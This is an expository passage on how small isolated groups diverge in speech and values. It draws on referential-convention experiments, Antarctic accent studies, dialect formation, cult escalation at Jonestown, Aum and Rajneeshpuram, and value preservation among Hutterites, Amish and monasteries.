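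## New accents, private vocabulary and new dialects

Speech gives the most precise evidence of how fast small groups diverge, because researchers can count words and measure vowels, and some records go back centuries. Two people can develop a private vocabulary in under half an hour, and a crew's accents can begin to shift in one winter. A new dialect takes about three generations to settle, and a language takes many centuries to replace much of its basic vocabulary.

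### Private codes

In *Referring as a collaborative process* (Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, 1986), two students sat on either side of a screen with the same twelve cards, each showing an abstract figure made of geometric shapes. One student, the director, described the figures in order so that the other could arrange the cards to match. Eight pairs did this six times, which took about 25 minutes. Directors used an average of 41 words per figure the first time and 8 the sixth time. One director first described a figure as a person skating with both arms stuck out in front, and by the end called it "the ice skater". In a later experiment, reported in *Coordinating beliefs in conversation* (Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark, 1992), one pair got down to four words.

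Partners can be so brief because they have worked out the description together. The director offers a phrase, and the partner accepts it, questions it or asks for more. Once both have accepted a description, a shorter form is enough to recall it. Partners accepted the director's opening phrase without discussion for 18% of the figures in the first trial and 84% in the sixth.

In earlier experiments by Krauss and Weinheimer, people shortened their descriptions only when the listener could talk back. The twelve settlers should therefore develop shorthand with each other much faster than with people at home who write once a month, and they shouldn't develop any from listening to broadcasts.

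A code that works for one pair may not work for anybody else, and *From partners to populations* (2021) notes that people don't necessarily carry it over to a new partner. In an experiment in *Generalizing meanings from partners to populations* (2020), 92 people in small networks played the same kind of game with three neighbours in turn. The paper argues that people use what they learn from each partner to infer what the rest of the community will understand, which is how a private code could become a group's convention. Codes may also spread to new subjects. In *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents* (2025), pairs practised on one set of figures, and the researchers compared how people described related figures before and after and found that the conventions carried over.

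A private code saves time among the people who share it, but not when an outsider needs to understand it. Weber and Camerer (2003), in *Cultural Conflict and Merger Failure*, used a similar game to study why so many company mergers fail. A student acting as manager described 8 of 16 pictures of offices to a student acting as employee, who had to pick them out in order. The faster they finished, the more both earned. Over 20 rounds, the pairs' average time fell from 249 seconds to 48. One pair first described a picture in several sentences, covering three people, their clothes and the charts on their computers, and later called it "PowerPoint". Other pairs called the same picture "Guy hunching" or "Woman sitting, smiling". One pair named a picture after a professor whose class they were both taking.

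Weber and Camerer then merged pairs, so that a manager from one pair had to direct both their old partner and an employee from the other pair. All 11 merged groups slowed down at first, and the average time jumped to 130 seconds. It was still 61 seconds in the last five of the ten rounds after the merger, compared with 52 in the last five rounds before it. Three-person groups that had played together from the start were as fast as pairs, so the extra person didn't cause the slowdown.

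Although the players had the full record of both pairs' times and could win money for an accurate forecast, they expected an average of 69 seconds after the merger, and the actual average was 86. They tended to blame each other. Employees rated their old manager's ability at 6.7 out of 9 and the new one's at 4.8. In one session, the manager kept identifying a picture by its coffee mugs, while the new employee knew it by the cupboard at the back. The manager lost her temper when the employee asked about the cupboard.

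About 20 rounds of practice with 16 pictures were enough to cause the conflict. Settlers who had lived together for years would have shorthand for hundreds of people, places and past events, and would probably overestimate how well a newcomer could follow them. This might partly explain why Antarctic winter crews resent their replacements, though the crews have other reasons too.

### One Antarctic winter

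Accents change more slowly than vocabulary, and without anyone deciding to change them. For *Phonetic change in an Antarctic winter* (2019), Harrington, Gubian and colleagues recorded 11 of the 26 people who spent the winter of 2018 at a British Antarctic Survey station. Eight had grown up in England, one was American, one was a native German speaker and one a native Icelandic speaker. The researchers recorded each person once in September 2017, when the group hardly knew each other, and four times in Antarctica between March and August 2018, about six weeks apart. Each time, the winterers read out a list of 29 words five times.

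The researchers measured the resonances that distinguish one vowel from another, using the vowels in "flow", "food", "few" and the end of "coffee". As a group, the winterers shifted only the vowel in "flow", which they came to pronounce slightly further forward in the mouth. The same change has happened in several English accents in recent decades, so it may be one that speakers make easily. People often pronounce vowels less distinctly when they speak fast, but these speakers had slowed down, so speed doesn't explain the shift.

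The winterers also began to sound more alike. Those whose vowels were furthest from the group's average before the winter tended to move the most. This pattern was statistically significant for every vowel except the one in "coffee". However, there was only one recording from before the winter, so someone who happened to sound unusual that day would later seem to have converged even if their accent hadn't changed.

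The researchers then tested whether listening alone could explain the changes. They built a computer model with 11 simulated speakers, each starting with one winterer's recordings from before the winter. In each step, one simulated speaker said a word to another. The listener stored what it heard if it was close enough to the right vowel, and discarded a stored example that fitted less well. The model left out friendship, prestige and national loyalty. After 5,000 steps, it predicted the forward shift in "flow" and the lack of change in "coffee". For individual speakers, it predicted the direction of change correctly more often than chance would explain, but it greatly exaggerated the group's shift in "food" and "few".

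Harrington and colleagues suggest that 5,000 steps may correspond to a longer isolation than the winterers had. But each simulated speaker heard only about 455 words, or some three minutes of conversation. Real listeners must give each word far less weight than the simulated ones did, presumably because they remember decades of earlier speech. The model can therefore help predict which way an accent will change, but not how long the change will take.

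The sample is also small and uneven. Two people, the German speaker and the American, account for much of the change, and the German speaker may have been improving her English. All the winterers knew what the study was about. Nobody recorded the other 15 people at the station, who probably talked to the 11 as much as the 11 talked to each other. Harrington and colleagues also cite an analysis by Sonderegger and colleagues of people who lived together for a reality television show, which suggests that accents may depend on social factors as well as on who hears whom.

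LMU Munich's project web page, *Longitudinal analysis in adults*, describes a plan to record the winterers again after their return. The 2019 results stop in August, so they can't show whether the shared accent lasted after the crew separated.

### Three generations

A new dialect needs children in order to form. The linguist Peter Trudgill bases his account of the process largely on New Zealand, where settlers arrived from all over Britain and Ireland in the mid-nineteenth century. He argues that the adults mostly kept their own accents but dropped some features that others found hard to understand. Their children heard many accents, none of them dominant, and each child combined them differently. The grandchildren's speech settled into one dialect. By about 1900, school inspectors were complaining about a colonial accent.

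Trudgill thinks the form New Zealand English took was close to inevitable. According to *Predicting Mergers in New Dialect Formation*, he argues that anyone who knew enough about the features the settlers brought could predict with great certainty which would survive. In his view, neither prestige nor a wish to sound like New Zealanders affected the result.

This resembles the neutral copying model, under which a vowel that 70% of settlers used would become the dialect's standard 70% of the time. *Neutral evolution* (2011) compares this prediction with the features of New Zealand English. Random copying would produce a less likely combination of features than the real one about 74% of the time, so the real dialect is unsurprising under the model.

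But Croft, Baxter and colleagues (2009) conclude in *Modeling language change* that Trudgill's theory isn't enough to explain how the dialect emerged, mainly because the process would take too long. A group of 100,000 people who copy each other at random needs about 69,000 rounds of copying to lose half of the variation in their speech. To fit that into fifty years, everyone would have had to reconsider their vowels almost four times a day. If children lean towards whichever variant they hear most, the dialect can settle much faster, and the majority's variant will win even more reliably.

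In a group of twelve, random copying leads speakers to settle on the same variants so quickly that there is enough time for it to happen. Trudgill's account may therefore fit a small island better than the colony he had in mind.

The founders of Tristan da Cunha spoke several kinds of English, and in 1827 a group of women arrived from St Helena, which already had a distinctive English of its own. The linguist Daniel Schreier, who did fieldwork on Tristan in 1999, connects some features of the islanders' dialect with these different founders. Others, such as "usta went" for "used to go", seem to have developed on the island. Two Italian sailors who stayed after a shipwreck in 1892 left their surnames but apparently had little effect on the dialect, which was already established. As contact with the outside world increased in the twentieth century, younger islanders moved towards more standard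 English.

Pitcairn's founders didn't share a first language. The language that developed there, Pitkern, takes most of its words from English, including "whettles" for food, from the sailors' "victuals". Its Tahitian words are most common for plants, fish and household matters, which the children would have learned about mainly from the women. The islanders also spoke English, which is what visitors usually heard, so it isn't clear when the mixture became stable. The islanders took it with them to Norfolk Island in 1856, where people call it Norf'k. Speakers from the two islands can still largely understand each other more than 160 years later.

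Most of what makes the speech on both islands distinctive comes from who the founders were, although Tristan also has local inventions. Twelve adults without children could develop plenty of jargon and perhaps a slightly more uniform accent, but the evidence from Antarctica doesn't suggest they would produce anything like a new dialect within a few years.

### Do small languages change faster?

In the 1950s, the linguist Morris Swadesh proposed that all languages replace their basic words, such as "hand", "mother" and "water", at about the same rate. For his list of 100 words, he put it at 14% per thousand years. Two languages that separated t thousand years ago would then share this fraction of the list:

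0.86^(2t)

The exponent is doubled because both languages change. After two centuries of isolation, the settlers' descendants would share about 94 of the 100 words with the people at home. About three of the differences would come from each side.

Linguists used Swadesh's formula to estimate when related languages had separated, but many doubted that the rate of change was constant. In 1962, Knut Bergsland and Hans Vogt showed that Icelandic had replaced only about 4% of its basic words in a thousand years, while literary Norwegian had replaced about 20%. At Swadesh's rate, the changes in Icelandic would have taken about 270 years and those in Norwegian about 1,480. Icelandic speakers were the smaller and more isolated population, so isolation doesn't always speed up change. Icelandic may have changed more slowly because Icelanders kept reading their medieval literature.

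Researchers test whether population size affects the rate of language change by comparing pairs of sister languages, which come from the same parent language and have had the same amount of time to change. They count a gain when one sister has a word with no relatives elsewhere in the family, and a loss when one sister lacks an inherited word that the other still has. Bromham, Hua and colleagues (2015) did this for ten pairs of Polynesian languages in *Rate of language evolution is affected by population size*. The languages with more speakers gained words faster, and those with fewer speakers lost words faster.

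Members of the same team later tested 153 pairs of languages from three large families. They found no effect of size on word gains in any family. They found an effect on word losses only in Indo-European, where smaller languages lost words faster. In a second analysis, that effect was no longer significant once they left out one recently separated pair, Upper and Lower Sorbian. The Indo-European database lists more synonyms than the other two, which may make real gains and losses easier to detect.

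Padilla-Iglesias, Gjesfjeld and colleagues (2020), in *Geographical and social isolation drive the evolution of Austronesian languages*, attributed the 153-pair study's result to its population figures, which were modern numbers of speakers even though the languages had been changing for centuries. The database it drew on gives Hawaiian, for example, only 2,000 speakers, although it was once one of the largest languages in the family. Padilla-Iglesias and colleagues used population estimates from before modernisation for 25 pairs, and also took account of isolation and three kinds of conflict.

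| Languages compared | Effect of more speakers on word gain | Effect of more speakers on word loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 Polynesian pairs | Faster | Slower |
| 81 Austronesian pairs | None found | None found |
| 14 Indo-European pairs | None found | Slower, but depends on one pair |
| 58 Bantu pairs | None found | None found |
| 25 Austronesian pairs, older population figures | Faster | Slightly faster |

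The effect on gains in the last row shrank from 0.52 to 0.09 on the model's scale when the researchers used population size alone, so it depends heavily on the other factors in the model. Some populations have also changed too much for one figure to represent them. Quentin Atkinson, a psychologist at the University of Auckland, told the Science Media Centre that Māori was a difficult case for the Polynesian study because the Māori population was very large before Europeans arrived and then fell steeply. Māori had gained and lost words quickly.

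The Polynesian results fit the neutral copying model's prediction that small groups lose variety faster, because a language that keeps fewer synonyms will show more losses. Padilla-Iglesias and colleagues found no reliable effect of size on gains and losses combined, which fits the model's prediction about long-run replacement. But some of the studies disagree about whether small groups lose more words or fewer, so the evidence for the model is weak.

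Isolation had a much clearer effect in their study, the largest of the five factors. Languages further from the nearest land inhabited by another culture changed faster, mainly because they lost words faster. The researchers attribute this to drift. Isolation can also slow change, however, as in Icelandic.

None of these studies covers a group of twelve. Aputai and Perai in Indonesia, two of the smallest languages in the 153 pairs, have about 150 and 280 speakers, and the word lists record changes over centuries. A trend among languages with hundreds to millions of speakers is not a reliable guide to how speech changes among twelve people over ten years.

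### Speech, norms and values

The two islands give little evidence that changes in speech are an early sign of deeper change. Such a sign would be useful, because recording a group's vowels is easier than getting an honest account of its morals. On Pitcairn, Tahitian words survived a sudden change of religion and are still in use. On Tristan, younger people's speech moved towards standard English over the same decades in which the islanders got used to wages and competitive sport. Outside contact probably caused all three changes, so the change in accent didn't necessarily cause or predict the change in values.

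Speech also changes in ways that values can't. A vowel can shift because of what people hear, without their noticing or having an opinion about it. People can say "flow" a little further forward in the mouth without giving anything up or having to defend it, but a settler who stops believing in private property has to reconsider what they own and how they treat the other eleven. The model of the Antarctic winterers predicted the direction of some changes without including motives, but a model of how twelve people change their minds about property would probably need to include them.

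Some groups treat speech as a sign of loyalty. Padilla-Iglesias and colleagues describe a seventeenth-century meeting at which the Delaware planned to replace some of their words so that their Iroquois enemies wouldn't understand them. But in the Austronesian pairs, languages changed more slowly in societies that were often at war with other cultures, which suggests that conflict doesn't usually speed up language change.

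Speech may affect relations with outsiders most when the two sides misjudge why they misunderstood each other. The students in the merger experiment recognised that the newcomer had a harder task, but still rated the newcomer as less competent than the partner they knew. Settlers whose shorthand confuses a visitor might likewise decide that the visitor is slow or unfriendly, and the visitor might think the same of them, even if the two sides agree on everything important.

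## Closed groups under charismatic leaders

A group whose members all follow one leader can, within a few years, accept rules that they would have rejected when they joined. Three well-documented cases are Peoples Temple, Aum Shinrikyo and Rajneeshpuram. Jim Jones, a white preacher with a racially mixed congregation, founded Peoples Temple in Indianapolis. Shoko Asahara started Aum Shinrikyo in Tokyo as a yoga and meditation group. Followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh built the town of Rajneeshpuram in Oregon. Leaders of all three groups committed serious crimes.

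The dates for the first two come mainly from the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Peoples Temple Timeline* and its *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*.

| Group | Years from founding | New demand or decision | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peoples Temple (1954) | 11 (1965) | Move to rural California with Jones | about 140 |
| | by 16 (1970) | Confess in public and accept the congregation's punishment | |
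| | from about 18 (1972) | Live communally in San Francisco, in many cases handing over all pay | about 400 |
| | 22 (1976) | Pass a test in which Jones falsely told leading members they were about to die | about 100 |
| | 23 (1977) | Move to Jonestown, a settlement in the jungle of Guyana | 1,000 by December |
| | 24 (1978) | Rehearse a collective suicide, at least six times | about 1,000 |
| Aum Shinrikyo (1984) | 3 (1987) | Leave home and family to live as a renunciate | 1,100 by 1995 |
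| | 4 (1988) | Accept beatings for slow spiritual progress | |
| | 5 (1989) | Accept, among senior members, that killing an opponent could save his soul | |
| | 6 (1990) | Give up saving the world and save only members | |
| | 10 (1994) | Treat Asahara as ruler of a separate state | up to 10,000 |
| Rajneeshpuram (1981) | 0 (1981) | Build a commune on an isolated ranch | a few dozen |
| | within 4 (by 1985) | Bring in homeless people as voters to take over the county government | about 7,000 in 1984 |

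Aum went from a yoga class to murder in five years, whereas Peoples Temple took 22 years to reach Jones's test of his leading members. Jonestown ended in November 1978, when more than 900 people died there by suicide or murder on Jones's orders. Aum members released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, and the police then arrested Aum's leaders.

Rajneeshpuram lasted the shortest time. SNAC's *Rajneeshpuram (Or.)* dates its founding to July 1981 and its collapse to late 1985. In three years it grew from a few dozen people to roughly 7,000 (the Oregon Historical Society's figure), so nearly all of its residents were newcomers. Most of them were presumably already devoted to the guru, so we can learn little from the town's growth about how fast anyone changed their mind. According to The Oregon Encyclopedia, courts convicted his second-in-command, Ma Anand Sheela, and several other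 leaders of various crimes, but those crimes are weak evidence of what the other residents would have accepted.

### How one demand leads to the next

Small commitments can make larger ones hard to refuse. In autumn 1988, an Aum member died during ascetic exercises that Asahara had ordered, and the leaders hid the death to protect the movement. A few months later, a man who had helped hide it decided to leave and tell the public, and the leaders had him killed. Anyone who objected to the killing would have had to admit that hiding the first death was wrong. Asahara justified the killing by extending the meaning of *poa*, a ritual to help the dead towards a better rebirth, to include killing people before they could commit a grave sin. The leaders used the same doctrine to justify the November 1989 murder of a lawyer who represented members' families.

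Peoples Temple changed in smaller steps. Members in Indianapolis had criticised themselves at "corrective fellowship" meetings. In California these meetings grew into sessions where the congregation heard accusations against a member, voted on guilt and chose the punishment. People who had spent years judging their neighbours for selfishness would have found it awkward to refuse when Jones asked for their own pay.

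Doubters also left, which shifted the group's average opinion even when no one changed their mind. In the earlier example, twelve settlers rated a plan to pool their belongings at 6.5 out of 10 on average. If the two least enthusiastic, who rated it 5, go home, the average rises to 6.8. Group polarization then starts from a higher point, and fewer people remain to argue against the plan. Peoples Temple had at most 5,000 members in California, of whom 2,000 to 3,000 attended regularly, so most members never moved to Jonestown. Eight young members had left in 1973, complaining in a letter that Jones promoted new white members over experienced black ones. The Jonestown Institute's *Timeline* lists further departures in 1975 and 1976, including a woman who left secretly after a beating.

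Aum's harsh routine put most young people off joining. Only about one member in nine became a renunciate, and these were the most committed.

Leaders also controlled what members could find out. In Jonestown, staff censored letters in both directions, and Jones read the news over the loudspeakers, choosing reports from Soviet and Eastern Bloc sources that were hostile to the United States. Before visitors came, residents had long briefings on how to make a good impression. Aum kept secrets from its own members, so ordinary members could not object to decisions they had never heard of. Even some senior people seem not to have known how far its weapons programme had gone.

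Meanwhile, leaving became harder. Communal members of Peoples Temple had given up their pay, and older ones had signed over their pensions in return for care. In Jonestown they were also 30 miles by road from the second-nearest village, and many had relatives in the settlement. Aum's renunciates had cut off their families and believed that people outside would spend aeons in hell. From about 1994, the movement kidnapped people who fled and brought them back. When a congressman visited Jonestown in 1978 and offered to take people home, sixteen asked to go. Others may have wanted to, but they would have had to ask in front of everybody else.

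Finally, nobody corrected the leader. Jones had a Planning Commission of about 100 people, but he made the final decisions himself. Aum's senior disciples competed for Asahara's favour and suggested people to attack. When one Jonestown resident, Christine Miller, argued against Jones at the last meeting, other residents shouted her down.

A group changes faster when everyone follows one leader, because members' random changes of opinion no longer cancel out. Suppose that each person's opinion on some question moves at random by about one point a year. The average opinion of twelve people who count equally then moves by about 0.29 points (1/√12), and that of a thousand people by about 0.03. If everybody adopts one leader's opinion, the group's effective size is one, and it moves by the full point however many members it has. Asahara first expected the final war in 1999, then in 1997, then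 in 1995, and the movement's preparations followed his dates. Jones was addicted to drugs and often incoherent by 1978, and Jonestown had no way to replace him.

### A prophecy that failed

Aum's beliefs survived an election defeat in February 1990, when Asahara and 24 followers stood for parliament and all lost, according to The Japan Times (2018). Asahara blamed a conspiracy, and that spring he taught that most of humanity was beyond saving.

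The classic study of such setbacks is *When Prophecy Fails*, which the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter published in 1956. They and their paid observers had joined a small group around Dorothy Martin, a Chicago housewife who claimed to receive messages from aliens. She predicted that a great flood would come on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers beforehand. When nothing happened, she announced that, according to a new message, God had called off the flood because the group had spread so much light. The psychologists reported that committed members then believed more firmly and began to seek converts, which they had hardly done before. Festinger used the case as a leading example of his theory of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict with each other or with the facts.

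In *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, Kelly (2025) used Festinger's newly unsealed papers to argue that the claims in Festinger's book were false and that the researchers knew it. Martin's followers had been recruiting for months before the prophecy failed. One of them, Charles Laughead, wrote to more than fifty editors and publishers in August 1954, and a magazine printed his letter. After the failure, the group fell apart. Martin soon told the editor of a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected a spaceship to pick her up, and none of the 24 books of her later teachings defends the prophecy.

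Riecken also influenced the events he was supposed to observe. Members called him "Brother Henry" and treated him as spiritually important. On the night of the failure, he mocked Martin's first explanation and went outside. She wrote the message about the light only after he came back and said his doubts were gone. He said in his notes that he could probably have taken over the movement if he had brought it a message of his own. The case is therefore better evidence of how easily a respected newcomer can steer a small group than of what believers do when left alone.

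Later researchers mostly did not find the pattern either. Kelly cites studies of a Pentecostal group, a Baha'i group and the Jehovah's Witnesses in which failed predictions did not increase recruitment, and in some cases reduced it. The scholar of religion J. Gordon Melton argued in 1985 that failed prophecies seldom destroy a group. Kelly replies that researchers mostly study groups that survived, and that two of Melton's five examples of survival had broken up immediately.

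Kelly may go too far in the other direction. Laughead suggested afterwards that perhaps their spirits had been lifted, which is the kind of reinterpretation that Festinger's theory predicts. He, his wife and Martin went on believing in messages from aliens. The real names of most other members are unknown, so nobody can check what they believed later. The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* covers the dispute, and not everyone accepts that Kelly's paper overturns the wider theory, which has inspired decades of other research. The 1956 study still supports the claim that people can keep a disproved belief for some days, and the broader outlook behind it for much longer, but it gives no good reason to expect them to recruit harder.

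The leader's reaction may matter more than the failure. Martin backed away from her prediction and her group dissolved, whereas Asahara blamed others and his group grew more hostile. His renunciates had also given up far more than Martin's followers, many of whom were only half convinced.

### Most new groups never escalate

Anyone who reads only about Jonestown and Aum will overestimate the danger of groups with charismatic leaders. After 1995, Japanese journalists spent years looking for the "next Aum" and gave that label to numerous groups, none of which showed violent tendencies. Many groups also disappear before they can change much. Kelly quotes a historian who found that some local flying-saucer clubs of the 1950s lasted only a few months.

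The exact proportion of new groups that escalate matters for prediction, but it is hard to establish because short-lived groups leave few records. Suppose that of 10,000 new groups, ten escalate and 2,000 have a dominant leader, including all ten that escalate. A group with a dominant leader then has a one-in-200 chance of escalating. The mechanisms above can explain how a group escalated, but they are poor at predicting which groups will.

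Scholars disagree about how far conflict with outsiders makes closed groups more controlling. The sociologist John Hall argues that Jonestown would not have become so controlling without the campaign against it by former members and relatives, who lobbied officials and journalists from 1977. Anthony, Robbins and Barrie-Anthony describe a "toxic interdependence", in which each side's hostility confirms the other's fears. In Jonestown, the relatives were right that Jones censored the mail, but their alarm also made him tighten security, which gave them better grounds for alarm.

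Aum fits this account less well. Its leaders were beating members in 1988, before the movement faced serious outside pressure, and the World Religions and Spirituality Project attributes its violence mainly to internal causes. Peoples Temple also punished members publicly years before relatives organised against it.

In Oregon the conflict was mostly legal and political. Pacific University's *From India to Oregon* says many local people were tolerant at first but turned against the commune as it grew. According to EBSCO, the state's attorney general argued that a town government tied to one religion violated the constitution. Without legal status as a town, the settlement couldn't comply with land-use law, and its leaders turned to winning elections instead. Outside hostility probably speeds up escalation, but it can't be the only cause, because the groups that journalists labelled the "next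 Aum" were also widely reviled and stayed peaceful.

### Isolation or the leader?

Peoples Temple moved three times under the same leader, Jim Jones, which helps to separate his influence from that of isolation. The World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Peoples Temple and Jonestown Enclaves Timeline* describes an ordinary church in Indianapolis, whose members had their own homes and outside jobs. In rural California, members lived scattered around a valley but increasingly kept to themselves, and public confessions became regular. In San Francisco they had more contact with outsiders, yet communal living expanded and Jones tested his leading members' loyalty. A dominant leader could therefore change a group greatly without isolating it.

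Jonestown was also isolated before its leader moved there. About 50 people lived there until early 1977, clearing the jungle while Jones stayed mostly in California. The American ambassador, who visited in 1975, found the atmosphere "quite relaxed and informal". Conditions became much worse after Jones moved there in 1977, but his presence wasn't the only change. Some 700 other people arrived around the same time, food and housing ran short, and his drug use was increasing.

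Aum's main commune was not far from Tokyo, and most of the group's members went on living ordinary lives. The renunciates refused contact with their families, which isolated them much as distance would have.

Isolated groups without such a leader have mostly changed more slowly. The Antarctic crews developed cliques and odd customs but nothing like these demands, and Tristan da Cunha's islanders lived for generations with nobody giving orders. Other closed communities, such as those in the next section, have kept their rules stable for centuries.

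Isolation under a dominant leader doesn't always lead to escalation. On Pitcairn, the children John Adams taught grew up devout, and the islanders eventually threw out the harsher Joshua Hill. Adams apparently never claimed a status above the Bible he taught from, whereas Jones told his followers he was God and Asahara claimed to possess absolute truth.

Removing the leaders also undid much of the change. KGW reports that Sheela and other officials left Rajneeshpuram abruptly in September 1985. The guru left in October, and by 1986 the town was deserted. Between 80% and 90% of Aum's members left after the arrests in 1995. About 1,000 people stayed with successor groups, which kept some of Asahara's teachings but renounced violence.

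Some members' values may have changed less than their behaviour suggested. Jones dropped religion altogether in Jonestown, where planning meetings and news readings replaced worship, but the older residents probably kept their Christian beliefs. One former member said people at the confession sessions told Jones what they thought he wanted to hear. But others believed the sessions helped them, and an Aum doctor whom Asahara chose for a killing said he had felt elated. For most members, no record shows whether they believed or only obeyed.

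## Communities that hold on to their founding values

Some small, separate communities have kept much of their founders' way of life for centuries. Any theory that isolation makes small groups diverge has to explain these cases. The best known are the Hutterites and the Amish, who both descend from the Anabaptists, Protestants of the 1520s who baptised only people old enough to choose. The Hutterites take their name from Jakob Hutter, whom the Austrian authorities burned to death in 1536. They live in farming colonies, mostly in western Canada and the northern United States, and own almost everything in common. The Amish follow Jakob Ammann, who broke with other Anabaptists in 1693. They own their farms and businesses privately but restrict technology far more than the Hutterites do.

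### The Hutterites: old sermons and new colonies

Hutterite preachers mostly read out old sermons, many from the seventeenth century, and explain them in the everyday dialect. According to Schabus's *The Hutterites* (2025), preachers have passed these texts down by copying them by hand. In 1641 an elder called Andreas Ehrenpreis told them to do the copying themselves instead of hiring pupils or scribes, so every preacher had to work through what he was going to preach. Children also write down the words of hymns, most of them from the sixteenth century, and learn to sing them from memory, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia.

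The copyists modernised the language. Schabus compares a passage against greed, written down around 1600, with a copy from about 1900. The spelling, grammar and several words are different, and the copyists had replaced an old word for a trough that nobody understood any more, but both versions advise against eating like a pig.

A written text helps because each generation can read the founders' own words instead of relying on its parents' memory. If one belief in twenty changed every time parents taught their children, 54% of the founders' beliefs would be left after twelve generations, or about three centuries. If each generation instead learned directly from the founders' text and misread one belief in twenty, about 95% would still match.

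A founding text doesn't ensure that a community follows it. The Hutterites have given up common property twice. One group in Transylvania dropped it by about 1707, and by 1738 plague had reduced the group to 36 people. In the 1750s the Habsburg government deported some Protestants from Carinthia, in Austria, to the same area. A Hutterite preacher gave two of them some of the old books. They and others converted, and in 1762 the converts restored common property. The Hutterites abandoned it again in 1819, in what is now Ukraine. A blacksmith called Michael Waldner revived it in 1859, after he and his neighbours had read the old texts and felt guilty.

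The Hutterites lived without their most distinctive rule, communal ownership of property, for a total of about 95 years. Newcomers from Carinthia brought it back the first time. When the community fled Transylvania in 1767, it had 51 Carinthians and only 16 of the original Hutterites, and its dialect became more Carinthian as a result. Despite these changes, the community was closer to its founders on property than it had been for half a century.

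A Hutterite colony ideally has 60 to 120 people. When it grows beyond that, it buys land elsewhere and about half of the members move there with their own preacher. In one branch of the Hutterites, the leaders divide the families into two matching groups and draw lots on the last evening to decide which group goes. The people who leave are therefore not a faction with its own ideas, unlike the islanders who chose to go back to Pitcairn. A colony's size also makes it less likely to lose a habit when it splits. If 12 people out of 120 share a habit and the colony splits in half at random, one half will be without it about once in 3,800 splits. This happens more often in practice because families move together. If a group of 12 splits in half at random, a habit that two people share will be missing from one half 45% of the time.

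*Modeling Group Size and Scalar Stress by Logistic Regression*, which uses 297 records of colony sizes at and after splitting, discusses the idea that colonies split because people can keep track of only so many relationships. *'Dunbar's number' deconstructed* gives reasons to doubt that idea, at least as a fixed limit of about 150. Studies of primates often find no significant relationship between group size and neocortex size, and the limit for humans depends on that relationship. Hutterite colonies may instead split because a colony of 150 has more men than jobs, or because quarrels become harder to settle.

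The colonies also monitor each other. When a colony nominates candidates for a new preacher, preachers from the whole branch can join the vote, and a draw decides between the last two. The winner serves a two-year trial. Women usually move to their husband's colony when they marry, and visiting preachers bring sermons that the hosts may never have heard. A colony of 100 is much less isolated than it looks, because it belongs to a population of more than 50,000 people who share the same books.

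Even so, the three branches, which formed between 1859 and 1877, have diverged from each other. Most women wear kerchiefs with large dots in one branch, small dots in another, and no dots in the third. The branches also differ in how strictly they limit telephones and computers, but they still share the same doctrine. This is roughly what we would expect if drift affected kerchiefs but not doctrine, although the disagreements over technology are deliberate.

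### The Amish: rules agreed twice a year

An Amish church district has some 20 to 40 families, few enough to hold services in each other's homes. Its rules, called the *Ordnung*, are mostly unwritten and cover clothes, technology and behaviour. Twice a year, about two weeks before communion, the members hold a council meeting. The ministers go through the rules, and each member says whether they agree with them and are at peace with everybody else. If the disagreement is serious, the district puts off communion until it has settled the matter.

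Because the rules are mostly unwritten, they could easily change a little each year without anyone deciding to change them. The council meeting makes that harder, because every member hears the rules there twice a year, perhaps 100 times in a lifetime. It also gives anyone who wants a change a regular occasion to ask for one.

Amish decisions on technology usually start when one person begins using something new. The ministers may ignore it, ask the person to stop, or take it to the council meeting. They care more about how a device would affect the community than whether it is modern. In Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, churches banned telephones from homes in the early twentieth century, but later allowed shared ones in small sheds outdoors, where people can call a vet but are unlikely to chat for long. Members may ride in cars but not own them, because people with cars would live further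 apart. Many farmers power machinery at the barn with engines but use horses in the fields, which keeps farms small.

The Amish have changed a lot, in ways that look inconsistent to outsiders. In several large settlements most households no longer live by farming, and men work in construction or run furniture shops with tools powered by compressed air. Many women sew the traditional dresses from polyester. But the churches have kept adult baptism, separation from the world, refusal to fight, and discipline, including the shunning of baptised members who break their vows.

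About 85% of Amish children stay in the church, by the usual estimates. They decide on baptism in their late teens or early twenties, after a few years of greater freedom. In the large settlement around Holmes County, Ohio, the strictest churches keep over 90% of their children, while the New Order Amish, who allow more technology, keep about 60%. Approval of the rules is only part of why people stay. Amish children leave school at about 14, and nearly everyone they know is Amish. A person who leaves before baptism avoids shunning but still has to start again with little education and few friends.

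### Monasteries and their visitors

Monasteries have no children to teach, so they preserve their values mainly through how they admit new members. The Rule of Saint Benedict, written by a sixth-century Italian abbot, requires a monastery to read the whole rule aloud to a newcomer three times in his first year, and to remind him each time that he is free to leave. The abbot must follow the rule too. If a visiting monk politely criticises something, the abbot should consider whether God sent him for that purpose.

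The Cistercian order began in 1098 because some monks thought others had become lax about Benedict's rule. The abbot of each founding house had to inspect its daughter houses every year, and all the abbots met annually to correct each other. In 1215 the Church told other orders to hold general meetings and appoint inspectors too.

Visits keep houses similar to each other, but they are less effective when all the houses change together. The early Cistercians refused to live on rents and tithes. Within about a century many of their houses had accepted both, and an inspector whose own abbey collected rents was unlikely to object. As with the Hutterites, the people who corrected the drift had gone back to the text. In the 1660s the abbot of La Trappe in Normandy restored silence and manual labour there, and his followers became the Trappists.

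### Do demanding communities last longer?

Besides these few famous cases, researchers have compared large numbers of communes. *Where Have All the Communes Gone?* (Bader, Mencken and Parker, 2006) summarises earlier studies, nearly all of which found that religious communes lasted longer than secular ones. The table compares two of those studies with the paper's own figures.

| Communes | Measure | Religious | Secular |
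|---|---|---|---|
| 143 in the United States, 1776–1900 | Survived ten years | 63% | 17% |
| 17 in California | Average life | 20 years | 10 years |
| 454 modern American ones | Survived from 1995 to 2000 | 86% | 78% |

One explanation for why religious communes tend to outlast secular ones is that members of a secular commune expect a better life now and leave if they don't get it, whereas a religious commune promises rewards after death, which nobody can check. Another is costly signalling theory, which holds that rules such as giving up meat, tobacco or outside friends put off people who want the benefits without contributing, so those who remain can trust each other to work. *Cooperation and Commune Longevity* (Sosis and Bressler, 2003) tested this theory on 83 American communes of the nineteenth century.

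Sosis and Bressler counted the demands each commune made of its members, such as a ban on coffee. The religious communes made more than twice as many on average as the secular ones, and religious communes that demanded more lasted longer. In secular communes, the number of demands made no difference to how long they lasted. Perhaps this is because members can argue more easily about whether a ban is useful than about whether God wants it. However, a commune that lasted fifty years had more time to adopt rules, and left more records of them, than one that lasted two, which weakens the evidence.

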